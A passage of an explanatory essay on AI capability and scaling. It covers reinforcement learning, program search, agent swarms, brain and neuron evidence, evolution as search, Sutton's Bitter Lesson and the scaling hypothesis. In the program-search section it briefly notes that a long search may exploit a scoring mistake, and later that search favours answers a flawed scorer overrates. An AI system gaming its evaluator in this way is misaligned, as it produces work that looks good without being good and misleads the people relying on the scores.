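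### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities, while others think it only makes existing ones easier to sample. One test is to give the model many attempts at each problem before and after training. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 60% of the time and the other never. Its average success rate on the first attempt rises from 5% to 30%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one.

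In the experiments described earlier, Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on many mathematics problems, which supports the sceptics. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the success rate both on the first attempt and within 1,024 attempts. The effect evidently depends on the task and on what the base model could already do.

The test also becomes less meaningful as the number of attempts grows. If a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. Raising its success on each step to 95% would let it complete the task 36% of the time. Nobody could have used the base model for this task, even though it could be said to have had the ability already because it would eventually have solved the task by chance.

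Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts and training allows a thousand attempts per problem, it has only about a 0.1% chance of solving a given problem even once. Developers therefore have to start with easier problems or teach the model some of the necessary skills first.

In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried teaching a model skills without help from a stronger one. They collected 64 of the model's own answers to every training question, had it comment on each, and kept the comments that correctly judged whether the answer was right. They then joined right and wrong answers into longer texts in which the model appears to make an attempt, check it, try again and end with a correct answer. After training on these texts, the model did worse than some alternatives, but after reinforcement learning as well,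 it did better on harder versions of the puzzles and lost less of its ability on unrelated tasks.

This suggests that the dispute rests on too sharp a distinction. The base model could already write right answers, wrong answers and criticisms, and the training taught it to combine them in a useful order. The evidence comes from models with at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do more of this without that training.

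AlphaGo Zero shows that reinforcement learning can add new abilities, since it started with random play and became stronger than any human player. Its search regularly found better moves than its network would have chosen, and the network learned to imitate them. In the usual reinforcement learning for language models, by contrast, the verifier can only choose among the model's own attempts.

### Searching for programs

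A language model can also guide a search through programs. Levin search, described earlier, is infeasible for all but tiny programs unless something makes the right ones more probable, and a model trained on a lot of code does this.

In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model receives some of the best programs found so far and writes new versions. An evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best go into later prompts. Because the score can improve a little at a time, the system doesn't have to find the whole answer at once. Suppose a program needs ten separate improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of finding each one on each attempt. The chance of finding all ten in a single attempt is 10^(−20). If the evaluator can detect each improvement and the system keeps it, about a thousand attempts are enough.

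The saving disappears if the improvements work only in combination, because the score doesn't improve until all ten are in place. A person also has to write the evaluator, which is easy when the aim is to make a program faster or find a larger mathematical object of a known kind, but much harder when the aim is vaguer. A search that runs long enough may also find a program that exploits a mistake in the scoring.

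### Many agents in parallel

Developers now run many agents (language models that use tools and work through long tasks) on the same problem. If the agents work independently, running more of them is the same as making more attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the power law above implies that a thousand times as many attempts would still fail to solve 44% of the previously unsolved issues.

Agents can instead divide the work and share results, which may help more, but some steps have to wait for others. If a tenth of a project has to be done in order, even a thousand agents can finish it only about ten times as fast as one.

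Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents mostly increases speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. However, these figures don't measure the quality of the experiments, and some of the tokens may have gone to other useful work. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like.

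Many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If the number of agents made the difference, the result would be a strong counterexample. Testing this would require giving a single agent, or a small group, the same model and total compute.

### Where search can replace learning

In a game, search can make up for a weaker network because the rules specify the legal moves and determine who has won. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note that a text has far more possible continuations than a game has legal moves, and that for many early uses of language models, checking an answer was about as hard as writing it. They suggest that search has since become more useful because models produce better candidates and people give them harder problems in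 science and programming, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding one.

Search with a verifier works best in software with thorough tests and mathematics with formal proofs, but even there the verifier checks only part of the problem. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to test, and a proof checker can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

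Where no reliable test exists, developers can train a model to score answers, but a search will then favour answers that the scorer overrates. Suppose answer quality and the scorer's errors both follow a bell curve with the same spread. On average, half of the top answer's apparent advantage over a typical answer is error. More search still improves the top answer in this case, but by less than its score rises. If the scorer sometimes makes enormous mistakes, the top answer may rank first almost entirely because of one of them.

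Some answers can't be checked for years, such as a plan for reforming a school system or a choice between two lines of research. A model can quickly generate many options and compare their likely consequences, but the comparison is only as good as what the model has already learned about schools or the research field.

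## What do brains and evolution show about scale and design?

The human brain is the only known example of the general intelligence that AI researchers are trying to build. Its size, wiring and experience correspond roughly to a model's compute, architecture and data, and evolution corresponds to the search for a design. Researchers can't enlarge a chimpanzee's brain while keeping everything else the same, so most of the evidence comes from comparing species that differ in several ways at once.

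### Counting neurons

Elephants and many whales have larger brains than people. Biologists long explained this by treating the human brain as exceptionally large for its body. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, argued that brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Her laboratory had developed a way to count neurons by turning brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, staining the neurons' nuclei, counting a sample and scaling up.

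Herculano-Houzel reports in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because its neurons are larger. In primates, a brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A rodent brain as heavy as a human one would have about 12 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, as the primate rule predicts for its size. She therefore calls it a scaled-up primate brain, and thinks people may owe their abilities mainly to the number of neurons. Her figure of 28 billion for chimpanzees is a prediction from the same rule rather than a count.

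Even on this account, design matters, because the way primates pack their neurons makes large numbers of them feasible. Energy also limits how many neurons a brain can have. Every billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that human ancestors added need about 360. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cooking made this increase possible by letting people eat enough in much less time.

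The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is a rough estimate. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four male brains, which are consistent with an average from 73 to 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains implies 61 to 73 billion. But even 61 billion is more than twice the chimpanzee figure, so the uncertainty hardly affects the comparison between the two species.

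Elephants were harder to fit to the theory. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that people have more neurons than any other animal, but in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), she, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion in an African elephant. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contained 97.5% of them. The cortex, the folded outer layer, had only 5.6 billion, compared with 16.3 billion in people. The team concluded that the neurons in the cortex are the ones that matter. That is plausible, since the elephant may need its huge cerebellum to control its trunk and process very low-pitched calls. But Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed counting both regions together, so this version of the theory was partly a response to the elephant results.

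Whales are a further test. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has more cortical neurons than people do. They used stereology, which extrapolates from tissue samples viewed under a microscope. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied the suspension method to another species and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where stereology had given 12.8 billion. They suspect that the earlier studies sampled too little tissue. If so, this whale's two-kilogram cortex has about as many neurons as a macaw's. However, they counted only half the brain of one animal, and Herculano-Houzel was on the team. The pilot whale is still a possible counterexample.

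### Differences in wiring

Two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired differently. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025), Bryant, Camilleri and colleagues compared brain scans of people, chimpanzees and macaques. For each point on the cortex, they estimated its connections to 18 bundles of nerve fibres that all three species have, then looked for the point in the other species with the most similar connections.

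Many points in the human temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and towards the back of the brain, had no good match. This was partly because a bundle of nerve fibres called the arcuate fascicle reaches much further into the temporal lobe in people. In a database of brain-imaging experiments, the areas that differed most were associated with language and social thinking.

The human brain therefore differs from a chimpanzee's in more than size, although the two share the same fibre bundles and the differences lie in how far these extend. The human scans had a higher resolution than the chimpanzee scans, which may have exaggerated some differences. Enlargement itself also changes wiring. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, a primate cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many that send fibres to distant areas. Bryant's comparison doesn't separate such by-products of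 enlargement from changes that natural selection favoured directly.

### Does the cortex run one learning algorithm?

In 1978, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex consists of small columns that process their inputs in the same way. *The life of the cortical column* quotes him as writing that "there is nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes. If Mountcastle was right, evolution could have made a brain more capable by adding copies of one good circuit, much as developers enlarge a transformer by adding layers.

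The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex* describes how neurons in the auditory cortex then responded to the orientation and direction of movement of what the animals saw, as neurons in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, the ferrets learned to distinguish lights from sounds using the rerouted pathway, and lost the ability when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

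*Against cortical reorganisation* objects that detecting a light is simple and doesn't require sensitivity to orientation. The auditory cortex may have applied its usual processing to an unusual signal. That is compatible with both senses using one algorithm, but it doesn't show that any piece of cortex can learn any task.

The anatomy is also less uniform than Mountcastle believed. He relied on a finding that the number of neurons beneath a given area of cortical surface is about the same everywhere. Later counts found about 80,000 neurons beneath each square millimetre in humans and 11,000 in elephants. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, note that the standard diagram of the repeated circuit comes from the primary visual cortex, which has unusually dense and distinct layers. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*,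 which defends a common circuit for the senses, leaves out the frontal cortex, citing evidence that this region computes differently.

Some specialised brain structure is present before an animal has had a chance to learn. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) mentions that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them when they first see some. Damage to one area of the human cortex permanently removes much of a person's ability to process faces. But people still have to learn which face belongs to whom. The cortex could therefore use similar learning rules throughout, while its inherited connections determine what each area learns easily. In machine-learning terms, this would be a fairly general algorithm with many inductive biases.

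### Why are people so much more capable than chimpanzees?

Chimpanzees and people shared an ancestor only about six or seven million years ago, and human brains have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains. Yet people build power stations, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, who have all written about how fast AI might advance, draw different lessons from this.

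Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argues that fairly small evolutionary changes to an ape brain produced enormous gains. If better design brought rapidly diminishing returns, humans would have needed far larger brains or far longer to evolve. A modest improvement in an AI's design might likewise have a very large effect.

Hanson, an economist, gives most of the credit to accumulated knowledge. Suppose every generation invents ten useful techniques but loses 10% of those it inherited. The stock levels off at 100, when losses equal inventions. If the loss falls to 1%, it levels off at 1,000. A species that becomes slightly better at copying its elders can therefore end up with ten times the technology, without any individual being a better inventor. On this view, an AI would need a great deal of content from many sources as well as a good design.

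Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Once such abilities began to help human ancestors survive, selection could make many easy improvements that it had passed over. Developers already select AI systems for usefulness, so they shouldn't expect a similar jump in ability. This argument is weaker for pretraining, which selects models for predicting text, than for later training on practical tasks.

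Culture explains a lot, since people with brains like ours lived for more than 100,000 years without writing or farming. But it can't explain everything, because chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes did not learn to talk as children do. Yudkowsky's and Hanson's accounts are easier to combine than their dispute suggests. A small change in design could have made people better at copying one another, and culture could explain the rest. The brain areas that differed in Bryant's scans fit this explanation, because they are involved in language and social thinking, which people use to pass on knowledge.

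### Ranking animals and machines by lifetime compute

A 2022 proposal ranks animals and neural networks by the total number of operations each performs while learning. For an animal, this is the brain's estimated operations per second multiplied by the time it spends learning.

| System | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 |
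| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

The order is roughly what most people would expect, and it requires no ingredient unique to humans. But the proposal relies on general impressions of ability for a small set of examples, and the animal figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. AlphaGo ranks just below a cat, although it can only play Go. Larger brains also tend to have more neurons and belong to animals with longer childhoods, so many other measures would produce a similar order.

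Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twice the human estimate, but GPT-4 was much less able than a person to carry out long projects. This doesn't refute the proposal, which forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2032, because the human estimate is so uncertain. The proposal applies only to systems with sufficiently flexible and efficient designs, so it can't show that design is unimportant.

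### The genomic bottleneck

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. His examples include colts that can walk within hours of birth, spiders that are born ready to hunt, and deer mice that were raised by foster mothers of a different species but still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. He asks how the genome can encode such behaviour.

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes 6 × 10^9 bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Zador assumes that the brain has 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so a full wiring diagram would need:

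10^11 × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

Listing every connection in the human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold, even if every letter of the genome described the brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing them takes under 60,000 bits, which a genome could easily hold.

Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. In a large brain, the genome has to specify rules for growing connections, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which would wire a grid of any size. Rules this compact have to be reusable, so they may also work in situations that never arose during evolution. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* treats the limit as lossy compression. Its results suggest that compressing an artificial network in a similar way favours simple circuits that adapt to change.

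The size of the human genome limits innate knowledge more than innate design. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, several hundred times the genome's 0.75 gigabytes, so people can't inherit anything like a trained language model. But the genome could hold a far more elaborate architecture and learning algorithm than the short programs that define and train a transformer.

Zador concluded in 2019 that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities, and that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models, whose architecture nobody copied from the cortex, have since made that comparison outdated. His calculation still holds, but it doesn't show that machines need the same innate structure as animals.

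### How much data does a child need?

A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 73 million by age ten. DeepSeek V3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 150,000 times as many. The model knows far more facts and languages than the child, but nobody knows how to train a language model to a ten-year-old's general competence on 73 million words.

Children also learn by seeing, touching and acting. By a rough estimate, a human brain receives 10^16 bits of data over a lifetime, about a thousand times as much as the text used to train Chinchilla. Much of this data is repetitive, since a room looks almost the same from one second to the next. Children born blind receive far less of it and still learn to speak and reason, so the extra data probably explains only part of why children need fewer words than language models.

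The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people are useful workers largely because they learn on the job. Laboratories pay for special training problems that teach models to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet. Most of these would be unnecessary if models learned as people do, so Patel infers from the spending that something important is missing. His argument is good evidence that models and people learn differently, but weaker evidence about what AI can do, because a laboratory can train a model once at great expense and then run a million copies, whereas every person has to learn separately.

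A common reply is that evolution served as pretraining. Zador describes two nested loops, in which evolution adjusts the genome over generations and learning adjusts the brain within a lifetime. Evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals, so counting only the child's experience leaves out most of the data.

This reply is partly right, but the genome is too small for evolution to have passed on much detailed knowledge, and algebra and computer programming are far too recent for it to have prepared people specifically for them. Evolution must mostly have passed on useful biases and a good way of learning. The closer comparison is therefore with the years of research that produced a model's architecture and training method. If so, the gap in data is a reason to look for a better learning algorithm, although more data may be a workable substitute.

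### Evolution as a search

Evolution found that learning algorithm without understanding it. It produced variants and kept those that left more descendants. Because evolution builds on partial improvements, as AlphaEvolve does with programs, it is far more efficient than trying complete designs at random, though people often call it brute force.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 how much compute it would take to repeat evolution's search. She assumed that the nervous systems alive at any time together performed about 10^25 operations a second. Over roughly 10^16 seconds, or several hundred million years, that is 10^41 FLOP. This is 10^16 times the estimate for one human lifetime, and far beyond any training run.

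The figure could be much too high, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which depended on immunity to disease and a good sense of smell as well as intelligence. Engineers who selected directly for intelligence might need far fewer trials. The figure could also be too low, because it counts only the computation nervous systems did, and a simulation would also have to provide a world for the animals to live in.

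Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a deeper problem in 2012, which is that observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. If evolution produces intelligence on one in a billion planets like the early Earth, the inhabitants of that planet would still see a single successful search. They might assume that repeating it once would be enough, when they should expect to need about a billion attempts. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 would then become 10^50. How much weight this deserves depends on disputed rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Some of those rules favour theories under which more observers exist, which largely cancels the effect.

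Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence among animals outside the human line. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. People would exist whether or not crows were clever, so the crows' cleverness suggests that evolution can reach that level fairly easily, at least once animals have nervous systems. This evidence doesn't cover the last step to human intelligence, which happened only once. But if Herculano-Houzel is right that this step consisted mostly of adding neurons of the usual primate kind, it probably wasn't the hardest one.

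## Does the history of AI show that cognitive design is unnecessary?

Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory of how minds work. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks AI researchers should do without such theories too. In a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods with a lot of computation beat systems that contain people's knowledge. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

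1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
2. Search and learning can keep making use of extra computation, apparently without limit.
3. Knowledge that people build into a system helps at first, but progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. Therefore, search and learning win in the long run, and researchers should stop building in their own ideas of how minds work.

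Whether a hand-built or a learning system performs better can depend on when they are compared. Suppose a hand-built speech recogniser gets 20% of words wrong, and each year of expert work removes a tenth of the remaining errors. A learning system starts at 40%, but its errors halve each time compute grows tenfold, which happens every two years. After two years the hand-built system is ahead, with 16% errors to the learning system's 20%, so a researcher with a two-year grant would have had good reason to back the experts. After four years it is behind, with 13% to the learning system's 10%.

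Sutton accepts that people could combine the two approaches. But he thinks that in practice, time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their choice, and building in human knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

### Does computation keep getting cheaper?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that Moore's law was slowing, and that some chip designers thought the time to double the computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. Power was another problem, since a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20. Brooks also thought that training had become so expensive that only very large companies could afford it, and that this was not a sustainable way to make progress.

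Laboratories have sustained the growth in compute so far by spending more. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute used to train the best-scoring language model grew about 5,000-fold between October 2022 and March 2025. Even if the price of computation had halved every year, it would have fallen only about fivefold in that time, so most of the growth must have come from bigger budgets and longer training runs.

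Sutton's premise therefore needs a small correction: much more computation did become available, but its recent growth has depended on investors as well as on better chips, and budgets can't grow a thousandfold every few years. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest technology companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to capital spending. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said his company was more cautious because a slight miscalculation could ruin it.

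### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov to massive, deep search, but leaves out the 8,000 hand-built features in its evaluation function. Deep Blue is good evidence that search beat attempts to imitate how people play, but it combined search with a great deal of human knowledge. AlphaZero is better evidence for Sutton's view because it learned its own evaluation function instead of using hand-built features.

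Go fits his argument best, since AlphaGo Zero trained without human games and soon beat a network trained on them. People still supplied the rules and the method of searching through moves. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned to predict the results of its moves without being given the rules, but it kept the tree search.

Sutton describes a speech recognition competition that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Many entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes or the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states, such as the beginning and middle of a vowel. Each state produces sounds with probabilities that a program can estimate from recordings. The statistical approach won, and neural networks later took over more of the recognition process. For decades, though, statistical recognisers still relied on pronunciation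 dictionaries that people had written, so learning replaced human knowledge one part at a time.

Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Later ones used SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing a patch of an image by the directions in which its brightness changes. Sutton notes that modern networks do much better with only convolution and certain invariances. Brooks replies that humans designed convolution too. It applies the same detectors everywhere in the image, so a network that can recognise a cat in one corner can recognise it in another. He expects that learning this from data would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

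The comparison by Smith and colleagues showed that vision transformers did not need much more data than convolutional networks. Networks with even less built-in structure needed much more, so Brooks was right that the structure helps, but he overestimated how much of it a system needs.

The history would be stronger evidence if Sutton had not chosen the cases himself. Learning eventually prevailed in all four, and two are board games with exact rules and unlimited practice. A fair count would include projects in which a large general model added nothing. Rezaee describes one such experiment on forecasting time series, such as electricity demand. Researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems. The much smaller systems that remained did as well or better, with as little as a thousandth of the training and running time.

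### Cyc, Soar and ACT-R

Some researchers tried to build general intelligence directly from a theory of knowledge or thought. Douglas Lenat started the largest such project, Cyc, in 1984. Its staff wrote common-sense facts in a formal language, for example that people stop buying things when they die. Given that Ann died in 1990, Cyc can infer that she didn't buy a car in 1995. It also keeps statements in separate contexts, so the statement that Dracula is a vampire in a novel doesn't contradict the statement that vampires don't exist in everyday life.

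Over several decades, Cyc grew to tens of millions of statements. Faster computers let it search through longer chains of reasoning but could not add statements that nobody had written. Language models have since learned a lot of common sense from ordinary text. This supports Sutton's view that the contents of a mind are too complex to write out by hand. Cyc is poor evidence for his claim that built-in knowledge always helps at first, because it never led the field in general ability. Its problems may also have come partly from formal logic, which handles vague concepts and exceptions badly.

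Soar, which Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, provides mechanisms for thinking rather than a store of facts. Its if–then rules propose what to do next based on the current situation. When the rules don't determine a choice, Soar creates a subgoal to make one, and may simulate each option and compare the results. It then stores the conclusion as a new rule, so it can act immediately the next time.

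Soar both searches and learns, the two things Sutton recommends. But its original learning method only condenses conclusions that Soar could already reach from its existing rules, so it can't extract English grammar from a billion sentences. Later versions added reinforcement learning and long-term memories, but applications still took a lot of manual work. In 1997, simulated pilots built in Soar flew hundreds of missions in a US military exercise, using more than 5,000 hand-written rules.

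ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson, has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and the current goal. Each makes one item at a time available to a central set of rules, and only one rule can act at a time, about every 50 milliseconds. How easily ACT-R recalls a fact depends on when it last used it:

activation = ln(Σ t^(−0.5)), over all past uses of the fact

Here t is the time in hours since each use. If ACT-R used a fact four hours ago and again one hour ago, the sum is 0.5 + 1, or 1.5. If it used the fact only once, four hours ago, the sum is 0.5, so recall is slower and fails more often.

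Anderson designed ACT-R to reproduce people's response times and mistakes, so it didn't fail by its own standard when other programs became more capable. Cyc and Soar had broader aims and are fairer tests of cognitive design. But none of the three had anything like a language model's training data or compute, so their history can't show whether their designs would help a system that did. Developers have also brought back some of the old ideas in the software around language models, such as the scaffolding Bennett mentions that gives a neural network a persistent memory and identity.

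### Physics, causes and reusable parts

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues proposed ingredients they thought neural networks lacked. One was intuitive physics, such as the expectation that an unsupported object will fall. Another was the ability to build causal models, which explain how observations came about. A third was compositional structure, which lets a system make new ideas from parts it already has. For example, people can usually write a new letter after seeing it once, because they see it as a few familiar strokes joined in a certain way.

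The main example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DQN, a neural network, trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. The person could also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, whereas DQN would have needed retraining.

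Lake and colleagues thought a machine might learn some of these ingredients, as infants may, and did not insist that people program them in. This makes their position more compatible with Sutton's than it first appears. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero beat the human benchmark on the median game in a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play per game. It learned a model of each game and used tree search to plan with it. The result supports both Lake and colleagues' claim that a model of the world makes learning faster and Sutton's claim that the machine can learn what goes into the model.

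### Which kinds of design did Sutton reject?

Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered about the world, but he wants people to build in "meta-methods", or ways of discovering things. For a chess program, that would mean building in structure that helps it learn, such as a rule for learning from won and lost games, rather than domain knowledge, such as a list of good positions.

Sutton is inconsistent about what researchers should build in, however. He lists symmetries among the things they should leave out, yet he cites convolution, which has a symmetry built in, as part of the success of modern vision systems. A more useful test is whether the built-in structure stops a system from learning something true. As one reader commented under Brooks's essay, the structure should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones.

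| What people built in | What it supplies | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's features | Judgements about chess positions | Learned evaluation replaced them |
| Pronunciation dictionaries | Knowledge of how words sound | Networks trained on transcribed speech can do without them |
| Convolution | The assumption that nearby pixels are related | Still useful, but attention can match it with enough data |
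| Tree search | A way to try out moves before playing them | AlphaZero and MuZero kept it |
| Residual connections | A direct path for the training signal | Most large networks use them |

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, doesn't clearly support either side. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids. AlphaFold 2 compares it with related proteins in other species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together are probably in contact. It also makes estimates for every pair of positions and corrects them in groups of three, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. Another part of the network treats all rotations of the protein as the same shape.

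Bennett lists AlphaFold 2 as a triumph of scale, but its main training run used only 128 cores of Google's AI chips for about 11 days. It succeeded by combining learning with a design that suited proteins. Some of that design later proved unnecessary. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped the built-in handling of rotations and learned from randomly rotated examples instead, but it kept the step that corrects estimates of how parts of a molecule relate by considering them in groups of three.

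Brooks thinks learning systems only move human effort elsewhere, which he calls a sleight of hand. People no longer write rules for recognising a stop sign, but they choose the network, the training method and the images. Rezaee gives a more recent example, TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Its architecture isn't specialised for tables. Its bias comes mainly from pretraining on a huge variety of artificial problems, so people put their assumptions into the program that generates those problems.

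Brooks is right that this work should count toward the total effort. But work on a general learning method is often more valuable because people can reuse it. They now use the transformer for text, images and proteins, while Cyc's statement about dead customers helps only with questions on that subject.

The history therefore gives good support for preferring methods that improve with more compute over methods that need experts to write down more facts. It doesn't show that any general method will work. Each winning method had a structure that suited its problem or its hardware, and Sutton's argument provides no way to find the next one.

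### The scaling hypothesis and the Big Blob of Compute

Walton argues that the history of AI doesn't support the popular reading of Sutton, that scale is all a system needs, because newer small models often beat older large ones. He also argues that collecting more data eventually adds less variety, just as later darts thrown at a board land close to darts already there.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave a more careful version of the strong claim. Gwern argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as attention or convolution, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once. He contrasts this with a weaker hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind, that scale is necessary but researchers still have to invent the right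 algorithm for each of the brain's main functions.

Gwern also suggests why scale might produce understanding. A network could perhaps memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition needs, so training on few examples does little to favour the method. But there are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, and with enough training examples, memorising them needs more space than learning to add, so training favours the method. His evidence was GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

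Gwern admits that the argument once seemed to him like a magic trick. Models might have needed more text than exists, filled up with trivial facts, or required a different architecture to handle abstraction. After GPT-3, he thought that even recurrent networks would probably have worked and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. Even if he is right, efficiency can determine whether an approach is practical. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an LSTM would have needed about 1,400 times as much compute to match a transformer at 2023 budgets, which no laboratory could have afforded.

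Amodei had reached a similar view at OpenAI in 2017, in an unpublished memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race* quotes the memo's comparison with making snowflakes. Nobody can assemble a snowflake from bits of ice, but one will form in a large enough chamber with the right temperature, pressure and humidity. Amodei thought that intelligent behaviour likewise comes from a large mass of computation with little structure, shaped by training.

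He restated the hypothesis to Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview from February 2026. In his view, clever new techniques don't matter very much, and he remembers listing seven things that do:

- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal
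- normalisation and conditioning, two items that keep the numbers inside the network stable

The items on the list involve more design than the name suggests. People have to choose the data, the objective and the method of normalisation, and some of those choices have a large effect. In the experiment that swapped recipes and text from different years, newer text alone cut the compute needed 12-fold. The list also leaves out architecture, even though the transformer has a large advantage over the LSTM.

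Amodei now extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning. He reports that performance on mathematics contests and many other kinds of task rises by about the same amount each time training is multiplied by a given factor. The public evidence is less favourable to his view that techniques hardly matter. Khatri and colleagues found that performance levelled off at a ceiling, and that some techniques raised it.

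Amodei also expects training on a wide range of tasks to produce general skills, as training on broad data did in pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised badly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, though not very well. He concedes that nobody has explained why models need so much more data than people, but guesses that this won't matter.

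Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, told the *Financial Times* that he saw no sign of a slowdown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. He can see results that outsiders can't, but his company depends on people believing him.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

Sutton is not sure that language models support his argument, although they look like the best example of it yet and Amodei regards his own hypothesis as basically the same. Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that language models use massive computation, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge because they learn from what people wrote. He expects them to reach the limits of that text, and systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

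Part of Sutton's objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. A robot that pushes a cup off a table can check its prediction against what happens. A chatbot may predict how a user will reply, but its parameters stay the same if the reply is unexpected. Sutton also thinks that predicting tokens is not a real goal because it doesn't change anything outside the model, so the model has no standard for judging which of two answers is better.

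Patel replies that reinforcement learning can add a goal later. Models that began by imitating text later reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where an answer is right or wrong. He argues that imitation makes a model good enough to succeed sometimes, and that it can then learn from those successes. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can work out the consequences of an assumption without observing the world.

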